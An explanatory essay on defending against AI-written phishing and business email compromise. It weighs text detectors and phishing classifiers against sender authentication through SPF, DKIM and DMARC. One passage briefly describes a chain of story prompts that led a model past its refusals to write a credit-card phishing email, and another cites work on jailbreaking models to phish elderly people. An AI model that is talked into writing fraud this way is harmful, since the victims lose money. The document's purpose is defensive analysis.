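# Provenance Versus Content Inspection as a Defense Against Machine-Written Manipulation

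## What it means to check the sender instead of the message

A recipient or an email filter can judge a message by what it contains or by where it came from. Most defenses against email fraud do some of both. The balance matters more now that chatbots can quickly write "official-sounding emails" in a chief executive's name, as the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts it.

Suppose an accounts clerk receives this email: "Please pay the Harlow Print invoice today, $18,400, to the account below." The same words are a routine instruction if the finance director sent them and an attempted theft if a stranger sent them under the director's name.

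In phishing, a stranger sends a message that deceives its recipient about who sent it in order to obtain money, passwords or access. Official definitions also include this deception. NIST, the US standards agency, describes phishing as tricking people "by claiming to be a trustworthy entity", and the FBI's definition covers messages "purportedly from a legitimate company". When the message poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment or for data, the fraud is called business email compromise, or BEC. BEC is rarer than ordinary phishing but causes far larger losses. In 2025 the FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with losses of about $216 million, and 24,768 complaints of BEC, with losses of about $3.05 billion, second only to investment fraud. The average loss was roughly $1,100 per phishing or spoofing complaint and $123,000 per BEC complaint.

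Content inspection means deciding how to treat a message based on its text, links or attachments. Provenance means evidence of where the message came from. The clerk's email shows why someone might prefer provenance, but justifying that preference takes more steps than it first appears.

### Three questions about one email

A defense can check whether the text is malicious, whether a machine wrote it, or who sent it. People often confuse these checks, especially when they hope that a detector of AI writing will also detect fraud.

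A traditional filter checks whether a message's text is malicious, and two numbers measure how well it does this. Recall is the share of bad messages it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good messages it wrongly flags. Neither number is enough alone, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. The filter's usefulness also depends on how rare fraud is. If 100 of 10,000 emails are fraudulent, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate stops 95 fraudulent emails and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so more than half of what it stops is legitimate.

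There is a ceiling on what any such filter can achieve. For a filter that sees only the text,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ D,

where D is the total variation distance between honest and fraudulent texts. D is 1 if the two groups never overlap and 0 if they have exactly the same distribution. For payment requests like the clerk's, where a competent fraudster copies the director's usual wording, D approaches 0, and the filter can catch more frauds only by blocking honest requests at nearly the same rate. Better software does not lift the ceiling. Extra evidence can, whether that is the page behind a link, the history of the bank account or the identity of the sender. How close real phishing comes to this limit is an empirical matter, and plenty of it is cruder than the clerk's email.

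Whether a machine wrote the text is a separate matter, because honest people use language models too.

| | Typed by hand | Drafted with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Honest | Honest |
| Stranger posing as the director | Fraud | Fraud |

The verdict depends only on the row. A perfect detector of machine writing would identify only the email's column, so it would be of little use to the clerk in deciding whether to pay.

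Only 135 of the BEC complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of the BEC total. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when it refers to AI, so the count reflects what victims noticed or suspected. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI was involved. The complaints therefore don't show the true share of machine-written BEC, which could be many times higher.

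The rows do differ in who sent the message. Two kinds of evidence are called provenance, but only one identifies the sender. Tool provenance is evidence of which system produced the words, such as a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's developer plants in its output. Sender provenance is evidence of which domain, account or person sent the message. A watermark in the clerk's email would show that someone used a particular model, but not whether that person was the director.

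In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) makes a similar distinction for online disinformation. Rescorla lists four ways to tell false AI-generated content from legitimate material: detect the AI content, label the AI content, label the legitimate content, or identify the human source. In Rescorla's account, verifiable provenance can identify the system that produced the content or the person or organization that claims to have produced it. Each kind of provenance is useful on its own, and some content might carry both.

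These approaches also give attackers different incentives. A label that marks text as machine-made counts against the message, so a fraudster wants to remove it or use a model that never adds it. Rescorla points out that openly downloadable models make the second option easy. A credential showing that a message came from the finance director makes the message more credible, so the fraudster has to forge it rather than remove it. Digital signatures make this hard unless the fraudster gets hold of the signing key.

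Tool provenance matters most when the deception is about whether a model was used. If one operator runs a thousand accounts that pose as a thousand worried residents, evidence that a model wrote all their posts undermines the pretense that they are separate people. Tool provenance matters less for the clerk's email, which involves no such pretense.

### Why the harm is not in the text

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, supplied much of the reasoning behind the move away from judging text. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* is about a different question, whether developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but its first example is phishing.

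1. Phishing emails are, in the essay's words, "just regular emails". One might tell the recipient that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do every day.
2. The harm lies in context that the text does not contain, such as what the attachment does or what waits on the linked page.
3. The model that writes the email has no access to that context. It could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, which would also block marketing and other legitimate work.
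4. Defenses against misuse must therefore sit mainly downstream of the model, at the places where attackers put its output to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the threat was real. They had found in small tests that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. In 2025 they restated their argument with a longer chain of attack in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, has a model write the messages, then exploits the accounts whose passwords the attack obtains. No single task in the chain is inherently malicious. The information that makes the whole harmful exists only in the attacker's own code, which combines the tasks.

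Narayanan and Kapoor argue for moving the defense from the model to the recipient's side, but they leave open what it should examine there and do not call for authenticating senders. Their 2024 essay names email scanners and URL blacklists (lists of known malicious web addresses) as the best defenses against phishing. The 2025 version adds browser protections, operating-system security and user training. Scanning for suspicious patterns and blocking bad links are content inspection.

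Their first premise somewhat weakens their own recommendation. If a phishing email reads like a regular email, a scanner that looks only at the wording is no better able to identify it than the model that wrote it. Scanners do better because they can also open the attachment, follow the link or compare the address with a blacklist, which recovers part of the missing context. The clerk's email gives them very little to check, because it has no link or attachment, only a bank account number. To settle whether the request is genuine, they would need to know who is asking.

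In a side remark that comes closer to provenance, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think it is far easier to identify malicious users after the fact than to build safety into the model, because an investigator can look at an account that may have made hundreds of queries instead of judging each request alone. This also shifts attention from the text to the party behind it, although that party is the AI company's customer and not the sender of an email.

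### The reply that safety is sometimes a model property

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) answered that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or deployment setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already exempted content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual imagery of children. They also accept in a footnote that refusing all requests for nude images can be a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all requests for emails is hard to justify. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much legitimate use is lost for each misuse a refusal prevents.

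Two points support the reply in the case of phishing. First, some phishing texts are recognizable from their content. Rescorla reproduces a series of prompts, devised by Kang and colleagues in 2023, that leads a model through a story about a Ticketmaster employee until it writes an email offering exclusive concert tickets to anyone who emails back their credit card details. A model can recognize that request as suspect without knowing anything about the sender, which is presumably why the prompts needed the story. Second, a safeguard can be useful even if attackers can sometimes evade it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose estimating how much effort it takes to evade a model's safeguards and using that estimate to calculate the remaining risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that training models to refuse creates friction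 for casual attackers.

OpenAI's researchers have tried to improve on refusal while keeping the defense inside the model. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent, so they judge the safety of the output instead. This suits a biology question, which a model can answer in general terms while leaving out dangerous detail. The approach is a poor fit for the clerk's email, because a payment request has no safer, more general version that would still serve an honest finance director.

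The reply therefore answers the claim that model-level safeguards are pointless, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far. It helps the clerk much less. Hosted models may refuse some careless fraudsters, but Rescorla rates their guardrails as only modestly effective, and sophisticated users can run open models without any. The clerk can't know which model, if any, an attacker used. In a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, and they still favor strengthening society's defenses over restricting models.

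### What the case for provenance still needs

The case for defending downstream supports authenticating a message's origin only if three more premises hold: the attacker has to lie about who they are, someone can check the sender's identity, and the result of that check changes what happens to the message.

Phishing by definition involves a lie about who sent the message, but plenty of manipulation does not. Investment fraud cost complainants $8.6 billion in 2025, and the FBI describes cryptocurrency versions that typically begin with a stranger making contact by text message, social media or dating app. The stranger may lie about their wealth, expertise and intentions, but proof that the messages come from the stranger's own account would expose none of those lies. Checking the sender also would not catch manipulation by a political campaign or a salesperson who uses AI to write persuasive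 messages and signs them honestly.

Checking a sender's claimed name requires a record that ties the name to something the attacker does not have. Company domains have such a record, and three email standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, use it. These standards verify a domain, but the clerk wants to verify a person. A fraudster can register a lookalike domain and authenticate mail from it, because the fraudster owns it. The fraudster can also break into the director's mailbox, and a message from the director's real account passes any check on where it was sent from. The FBI's definition of BEC includes compromised email accounts. Authentication between individuals is weaker still. Rescorla finds no widely accepted way for one person to authenticate another securely over the internet, so people rely on a familiar face or voice, both of which AI can now clone.

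A filter can reject a message automatically after checking the sender, but a human recipient has to notice the result and give it weight. According to ANSI's *NIST Computer Scientist Publishes Article on Phishing* (2023), NIST's researchers identified two sets of factors that determine whether people click on a phishing email: the cues they can observe and their own context. A warning that the sender is unverified adds one more cue. If a clerk is expecting an invoice from Harlow Print that week, the warning competes with that expectation.

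A missing credential is stronger evidence of fraud when more honest senders have one. If a share c of honest messages carry the credential and no fraudulent ones do, its absence multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/(1 − c). At 10% adoption, the odds rise by a ninth, and a filter that rejected every message without the credential would have a false-positive rate of 90%. At 99% adoption, the odds rise a hundredfold and the false-positive rate falls to 1%. Early adopters therefore get little protection from the credential, which gives others little reason to join. Rescorla describes the same adoption problem for the labels that some cameras now attach to photographs. So few devices add them that an unlabeled picture is not a strong sign of a fake.

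Even a widely adopted credential protects people only while they stay in the channel that carries it, and much impersonation fraud works by rushing victims out of that channel. In a 2025 case that Rescorla cites, a mother paid $15,000 after a deepfake of her daughter said she was in legal trouble.

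## Text detectors tested on malicious email

How well a filter can tell fraudulent email from honest email by its text depends on what attackers write, and until 2025 the evidence on that was mostly anecdotal. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago then worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to measure how much of the malicious email it intercepts is written by language models.

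### How much malicious email machines write

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of real emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025, including spam and business email compromise (BEC).

The main obstacle was that nobody can know for certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. The researchers therefore used the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before then, so any that a detector flags as machine-written count as false positives. The researchers ran three existing detectors on the corpus. They calibrated each one on the older emails, to measure its false-positive rate, and on a varied set of emails they had generated with language models, to measure how many it missed.

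Calibration of this kind makes it possible to estimate a share for the whole corpus even when the verdict on any one email is unreliable. If a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, and it flags a share q of all emails, then the share π that machines wrote is

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

Recall cannot exceed 1, so π is at least (q − f) / (1 − f). For example, if a detector flagged 1% of the emails from early 2022 and 20% of those from 2025, machines must have written at least 19% of the later ones if the false-positive rate stayed the same. That rate may have changed because people's own writing may have changed since 2022, perhaps by coming to resemble the chatbot prose they read.

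All three detectors found a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. With the most precise one, the researchers conservatively estimated that language models generated at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails in April 2025. The BEC figure is far above the roughly 0.5% of BEC complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI, but those complaints concern emails that reached their victims, not ones that Barracuda stopped.

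Attackers seem to use language models mainly to refine their wording. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that machine-written emails were more formal and sophisticated than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but did not differ significantly in urgency. It also describes multiple versions of the same message with small changes in wording. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which version gets past filters and attracts more clicks, as marketers do with advertisements.

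The largest limitation is that the corpus contains only emails that Barracuda caught. The title of Barracuda's post is therefore misleading, and the estimate describes caught emails more than those that reached inboxes. If Barracuda caught 95% of human-written BEC emails but only 70% of machine-written ones, a 14% machine-written share among the caught emails would mean an 18% share among all those sent. If machine-written emails were easier to catch, the true share would be below 14%.

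Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Hao as saying that AI's improvement of email quality "makes spam harder to detect". This is plausible, but it also cannot be tested on a corpus that contains no undetected emails.

### Why machine writing is poor evidence of fraud

Even if machines write half of all spam, the benefit of having filters block machine-written email depends on how often honest people use language models to write their own emails. The researchers did not measure this.

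Suppose that a detector of machine writing never makes a mistake and that honest senders use a language model for 20% of their emails. The 20% is an assumption. By Bayes' rule, a flag from the detector multiplies the odds that an email is malicious by

(share of malicious emails that machines wrote) / (share of legitimate emails that machines wrote).

For spam this ratio is 0.51 / 0.20 = 2.55, and for BEC it is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.7. A flag therefore raises the chance that an email is spam but lowers the chance that it is BEC. If 1 in every 1,000 emails is a BEC attempt, the chance falls to about 0.7 in 1,000 for a flagged email. Among 100,000 emails, the detector would flag 14 of the 100 BEC attempts and 19,980 of the 99,900 legitimate messages. An accounts clerk who trusted only unflagged emails would be slightly worse off than one who ignored the detector.

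The result depends heavily on how common machine writing is among honest senders:

| Share of legitimate email that machines write | Effect of a flag on the odds of spam | Effect of a flag on the odds of BEC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 10.2 | × 2.8 |
| 14% | × 3.6 | × 1 |
| 20% | × 2.55 | × 0.7 |
| 51% | × 1 | × 0.27 |

If honest senders use language models as often as fraudsters do, a flag doesn't help identify fraud. If they use them more often, a flagged email is less likely to be fraudulent than an unflagged one. Fraudsters will probably use the models more too, and 14% was already a conservative estimate. But even if a model wrote every BEC email, a flag would multiply the odds of fraud by only 5, assuming models write 20% of honest email. That would raise the chance of fraud from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000.

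The flag is better evidence of spam, but not good enough to block mail on its own. If half of incoming mail were spam, 28% of flagged emails would be legitimate.

Real detectors also flag some emails that people wrote entirely themselves. Researchers can correct an estimate for a whole corpus by subtracting the expected number of these errors, but this does not show whether the verdict on one person's email is wrong. Careful writers may be most at risk, since formality and good grammar are among the features that distinguish machine-written emails in Barracuda's data. A watermark could reduce these errors, but it would not change the odds above, which already assume a detector that makes none.

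### Filters that look for malice

Filters can instead look for signs of malice in the text, whether a person or a language model wrote it. But filters trained on human-written phishing may not work on phishing written by a language model.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten phishing detectors, as released and without retraining, on public collections of human-written and LLM-written email. Five detectors came from industry and five from academic research, including PiMRef, which checks the identity a message claims. The paper scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance.

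Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the LLM-written collections than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, still a poor score.

The collections differ in more than who wrote them, and Chen and colleagues warn that their overall comparison does not isolate the effect of machine writing. Two narrower tests come closer to isolating it. The first used three reworded versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, so only the method of rewording differed. The detectors' results changed significantly, and one detector scored 0.57 on one version and 0.01 on another. The second test kept the instructions the same but changed the model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, whereas a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%.

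Both detectors had overall scores of about 0.20 on the DeepSeek emails, which suggests that XGBoost caught so much phishing partly because it also flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

Chen and colleagues also found one reason why wording may be becoming less useful as evidence. They scored emails on pairs of persuasion tactics, such as an appeal to authority combined with a claim of scarcity. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every pair. In LLM-written mail, the difference remained for only two pairs, disappeared for seven and reversed for twelve, although all these effects were small. The models made phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs they made legitimate emails more persuasive by a larger amount.

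When honest people ask a model to make their emails warmer and more convincing, those emails become more like fraudulent ones, at least in these features. This may limit how well a text-only filter can work.

### Retraining and the problem of test data

One remedy is to retrain filters on machine-written phishing, and studies that do this report much better results. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on human-written emails. These were about 98–99% accurate on other human-written emails but only 87–93% on LLM-generated ones. When they were trained and tested on a mixture of both, accuracy was 96–99%.

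Eskandarian and colleagues designed a compact classifier whose recall, the share of phishing emails it caught, stayed at about 98% when it moved from human-written to LLM-generated emails. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that really are phishing, fell from 97% to 82%, so nearly one in five of the LLM-generated emails it flagged was legitimate.

Mixed training also does not guarantee that a detector will remain accurate on emails from new models. The test emails came from the same pool of sources and generators as the training emails, and Chen and colleagues found that changing the generator alone changes what a detector catches.

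Other studies report equally high numbers on weaker evidence. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) tested conventional classifiers on phishing emails generated by ChatGPT and Llama. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) asked general-purpose language models to judge an email's intent from its subject line and body. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Fred Heiding and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

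| Study | Test emails | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Eskandarian and colleagues | Human-written and LLM-generated emails, both phishing and legitimate | 96–99% accuracy after mixed training |
| Kulal and colleagues | 88 LLM-written phishing emails | 47–100% caught, depending on the classifier |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 100 hand-picked emails from older public collections | Up to 97% accuracy |
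| *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* | 381 emails | 97.25% accuracy, no false positives |

The perfect score is the least informative. Kulal and colleagues generated about 300 phishing emails and kept the 88 that seemed realistic. This test set contained no legitimate mail, so a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. Catching all 88 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

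Claude's lack of false positives is more encouraging, but 381 emails are too few to show that its false-positive rate is low enough when fraud is rare. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. If 1 in 1,000 emails is a BEC attempt, that rate would produce about eight false alarms for each real attempt.

A deeper problem is the source of the legitimate emails. Companies rarely publish their mail, so researchers often use the internal emails of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron supplied all the legitimate emails used by Kulal and colleagues and by Eilertsen and colleagues, and 98% of those that Eskandarian and colleagues initially collected. A classifier that compares Enron's mail with much later phishing can score well by learning to recognize the period or the company. Eilertsen and colleagues removed messages with specific references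 to Enron because their language models sometimes recognized emails as coming from the Enron collection.

Kulal and colleagues found that a phishing classifier's measured performance depends heavily on the period its test emails come from. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.5% on emails from the same years as the training data and 84.4% on later emails. Much of the later phishing predates ChatGPT, so ordinary change over time can degrade a text filter even without language models.

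Koide and colleagues' *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) gives GPT-4 an email's headers as well as its body, and Eilertsen and colleagues cite its accuracy as 99.7%. GPT-4 used signs of manipulation in the body to catch 124 phishing emails that did not impersonate a brand. But Koide and colleagues describe the sender's address as the most important factor in judging whether an email is authentic. Part of the system's success therefore comes from evidence about origin, although an address is weak evidence until someone verifies it.

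### How often people click

An email that gets past a filter still has to persuade its recipient. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 participants. The click rate was 19–28% for generic phishing emails and 30–44% for emails that GPT wrote. It was 69–79% for emails that people wrote with a method designed for phishing, and 43–81% for emails made with both GPT and that method.

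The gap between human and machine had closed in the later experiment with automated spear-phishing, where Heiding and colleagues report click rates of 54% for human experts, 54% for a fully automated AI system and 56% for AI with human help. Frank on Fraud's *Artificial Intelligence Achieves 54% Success Rate in Email Scams* (2025) reports 101 participants and a 12% click rate for ordinary phishing. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people and a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI equals human experts, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 54% and 12%. The experiment can't show how much of that gap comes from the model's writing and how much from tailoring each email to its recipient.

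*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) targeted 7,741 employees at a German university as part of the university's phishing training. Openly available language models searched each person's public information for useful details and wrote the tailored emails.

| | Generic email | Tailored email |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 4.1% clicked | 24.2% clicked |
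| Written by a language model | 3.7% clicked | 10.0% clicked |

Generic emails had almost the same click rate whether a person or a model wrote them, although the two emails used different pretexts. Tailoring mattered more, but the table exaggerates its effect. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who clicked less often. Among employees with such information, 5.6–7.6% clicked on the generic LLM-written email, depending on how much information was available. Tailoring by a model therefore probably less than doubled the click rate.

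The human author's tailored emails were more than twice as successful as the model's, but they took seven minutes each, and the researchers wrote only 100 of them. At that pace, a person would have needed about 386 hours to produce the 3,310 emails that the models tailored for about three cents each. On this evidence, AI helps an attacker more by adding personal detail cheaply than by writing better prose.

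These click rates measure people's judgment without the protection of a spam filter, because the university's filter let the experiment's emails through by arrangement. Employees also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which may have made them more careful. Eskandarian and colleagues summarize an 11-month study by Bethany and colleagues that measured whether staff at a large organization entered their login details, which is closer to an actual loss than a click is. Nearly 10% did so when LLM-written emails used internal information about the organization, compared with 0.2% when the emails relied on external information.

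*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 senior volunteers in California. Across 268 emails, 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 18%. The study included no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people but not that it deceives them more often than human-written phishing does.

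Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Heiding and Lermen argue that content alone generally cannot reveal a message's intention, and that attackers can use the same models as defenders to revise an email until it passes. They consider cryptographic authentication of senders a more robust defense. Their argument against relying on content is too strong for phishing as a whole, since the classifier results show that software can still distinguish plenty of phishing from honest mail. It is much more convincing for a message like the clerk's payment request.

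## Email authentication and how widely it is enforced

Heiding and Lermen recommend authenticating senders cryptographically, which email can already do. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving mail server check whether the owner of the domain in the From address authorized a message. They don't examine the wording, so writing the message with a language model doesn't help a fraudster pass the check. More than half of the most popular domains now have a DMARC record, but fewer than half of the owners who publish one ask receivers to block or divert messages that fail.

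### From the sending server to the inbox

Suppose Harlow Print, the supplier named in the clerk's payment request, emails its invoice from billing@harlowprint.example. The email carries two sender addresses. Harlow Print's server first gives the clerk's server an envelope sender, the address to which servers return undeliverable mail. The message itself has a From header, which holds the address the clerk sees. Email's basic protocol, which dates from the early 1980s, does not verify either address or require the two to match.

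The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the envelope sender. A domain's owner uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. The clerk's server looks up the list for the envelope sender's domain and checks whether the connecting server's IP address is on it. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues point out in *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026) that this does not verify the From address. A fraudster can use their own domain as the envelope sender, pass SPF, and still put Harlow Print's address in the From line.

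With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), Harlow Print's server uses a private key to digitally sign the body and some of the headers, including the From header. The clerk's server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS records to check that nobody has altered the signed parts. But any domain can sign a message, including the fraudster's. A missing signature doesn't prove fraud either, because the clerk's server can't tell from DKIM alone whether Harlow Print signs its mail.

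DMARC ties both checks to the address that the clerk sees. It requires alignment, which means that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From address. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of the standard, set out a rule that amounts to this:

DMARC passes if (SPF passes and its domain aligns) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns).

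One aligned pass is enough. The rule applies only if the owner of the From domain has published a DMARC record.

Domain owners can choose strict or relaxed alignment. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, which nearly all owners find sufficient, requires only that both belong to the same organization's domain, so a signature from news.harlowprint.example aligns with a From address at harlowprint.example.

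The DMARC record also states how the owner wants receivers to handle messages that fail. A policy of none expresses no preference, quarantine asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder, and reject asks them to refuse it. Enforcement means a policy of quarantine or reject. The owner can also list an address where receivers send reports, usually once a day, summarizing which servers sent mail under the domain's name and whether it passed.

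### Three invoices

Three cases show how the rule works. In the first, Harlow Print sends a genuine invoice directly to the clerk. In the second, a fraudster sends a fake invoice with Harlow Print's address in the From line. In the third, Harlow Print sends a genuine invoice to the clerk's old address, and the server there forwards it unchanged to the clerk's current mailbox.

| | Genuine | Forged | Forwarded |
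|---|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From address | Harlow Print's | Harlow Print's | Harlow Print's |
| Domain of the envelope sender | Harlow Print's | The fraudster's | Harlow Print's |
| Server that connects to the clerk's | Harlow Print's | The fraudster's | The forwarding server |
| SPF | Passes, aligned | Passes, not aligned | Fails |
| DKIM | Passes, aligned | Passes, not aligned | Passes, aligned |
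| DMARC | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The forged invoice passes both SPF and DKIM because the fraudster has set up both correctly for a domain they own. It fails DMARC because neither check passed for Harlow Print's domain. If the fraudster used Harlow Print's domain as the envelope sender instead, SPF would fail because the fraudster's server is not on Harlow Print's list of authorized servers.

To get an aligned pass, the fraudster would need Harlow Print's signing key or access to a server on its SPF list. Herr and Levine warn that many owners have published SPF records that cover very large network ranges, and an outsider who can send from one of those networks may be able to pass. The working group that revised DMARC discussed dropping SPF as a basis for passing but did not reach consensus. Under relaxed alignment, someone who gains control of the DNS records for a neglected subdomain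 can also send mail that passes as coming from the parent domain.

A message can pass DMARC even if it comes from a lookalike domain or a hijacked mailbox. DMARC does not check the part of the address before the @ sign, so it does not identify the individual sender. It also does not check the display name, the free-text name that accompanies the address.

DMARC's designers considered including S/MIME, a standard that authenticates individual senders, but left it out. DMARC works at the level of domains, and S/MIME also requires a system for distributing each user's keys. Herr and Levine say that long-standing promises to make such systems easier to use have yet to materialize.

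### Why owners are wary of enforcement

The forwarded invoice passes only because of its DKIM signature. The forwarding server is not on Harlow Print's SPF list, so if Harlow Print relied on SPF alone and had a reject policy, the clerk might never receive the invoice. Herr and Levine therefore require domains with that policy to sign their mail with DKIM.

Mailing lists cause more trouble, because many of them change the messages they pass on. Suppose Harlow Print's bookkeeper posts a question to a trade association's list. The list software adds a footer, which invalidates the DKIM signature, and sends the post to subscribers with the association's domain as the envelope sender. SPF then passes for the association's domain, but DMARC fails because that domain does not align with Harlow Print's domain in the From line and the DKIM signature is no longer valid.

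DMARC can no longer distinguish the honest post from the forged invoice without further evidence. In both cases, an outside server has sent a message under Harlow Print's name, and the only domain that passes authentication belongs to someone else.

Enforcement can also harm people who had no part in the decision to enforce. If a subscriber's server rejects a mailing list post that fails authentication, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as invalid and unsubscribe them.

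List operators have adapted by replacing the author's address in the From line with one at the list's own domain. The post then passes, but this authenticates the list rather than the author, which loses some provenance information. Developers have also tried to preserve the original address. The best-known attempt, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), lets a forwarding server attach a signed record of the checks it made when the message arrived. Neither ARC nor any alternative is widely used.

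How much an owner should worry about these failures depends on how often strangers forge email from the domain. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of the domain's legitimate email fails DMARC, because of mailing lists or servers the owner forgot to set up, and that every forgery fails too.

| Out of 100,000 messages that use the domain | Forgeries that fail | Honest messages that fail | Share of failures that are forgeries |
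|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are forgeries | 100 | about 500 | 17% |
| 50,000 are forgeries | 50,000 | 250 | 99.5% |

The first row might describe a small company whose staff write ordinary mail and post to mailing lists. If receivers rejected every message from its domain that failed authentication, they would lose five legitimate messages for each forgery they stopped. The second row might describe a bank that sends only automated notices and that criminals constantly impersonate. Such a bank has a strong case for a policy of reject.

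Herr and Levine advise against a policy of reject for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. They say an owner who still wants one should first spend at least a month with a policy of none and an equally long period with quarantine, and compare the reports. They also tell receivers not to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is reject. Receivers should consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns or the results of content filtering. Without such evidence, they should treat the message as if the policy were quarantine. The main standard for sender provenance in email therefore relies partly on content inspection in doubtful cases.

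Herr and Levine acknowledge that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that few organizations think about how their policies affect it. They doubt their advice will change this.

### The revised standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, released the revised DMARC specification on May 20, 2026, after work that began in earnest in 2019, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The new version is a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of the IETF's Standards Track, while the previous version, from 2015, was only an informational document.

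The revision largely keeps the basic rule for passing but changes several details. Domain owners could previously ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Länge and colleagues had advised against this because an attacker could get around a partial policy by sending more emails. The revision replaces the percentage with a test setting, under which receivers apply a policy one level weaker than the published one. Owners can also now set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, which a fraudster might invent to make an address look official.

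Receivers have also changed how they decide which domains belong to the same organization. They used to consult a list of suffixes, such as .com and .co.uk, under which unrelated organizations register names, but different receivers could use different lists. They now look for DMARC records in the DNS, moving up one level at a time and making at most eight queries, so that an attacker cannot overload them with very long domain names.

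DMARC records keep the same version label under the revised standard. For that reason, and because DMARC took so long to reach its current level of adoption, Länge and colleagues, writing before the revision was final, thought it unlikely to have much effect soon.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require

Large mailbox providers have done more than the IETF to push senders to adopt DMARC. In October 2023, Google announced that it would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail starting in February 2024 (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*), and Yahoo joined the effort. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender that reaches that level once remains a bulk sender permanently.

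Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From address, and publish a DMARC record, which can have a policy of none. Google exempts forwarded mail and mailing lists from alignment, which avoids the problem with the bookkeeper's post. It may delay, reject or send to spam other bulk messages that are unauthenticated or unaligned, and it began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025. The listed penalty for having no DMARC record is milder. Those senders lose help with delivery problems, although Google's error codes also include a temporary limit on their sending.

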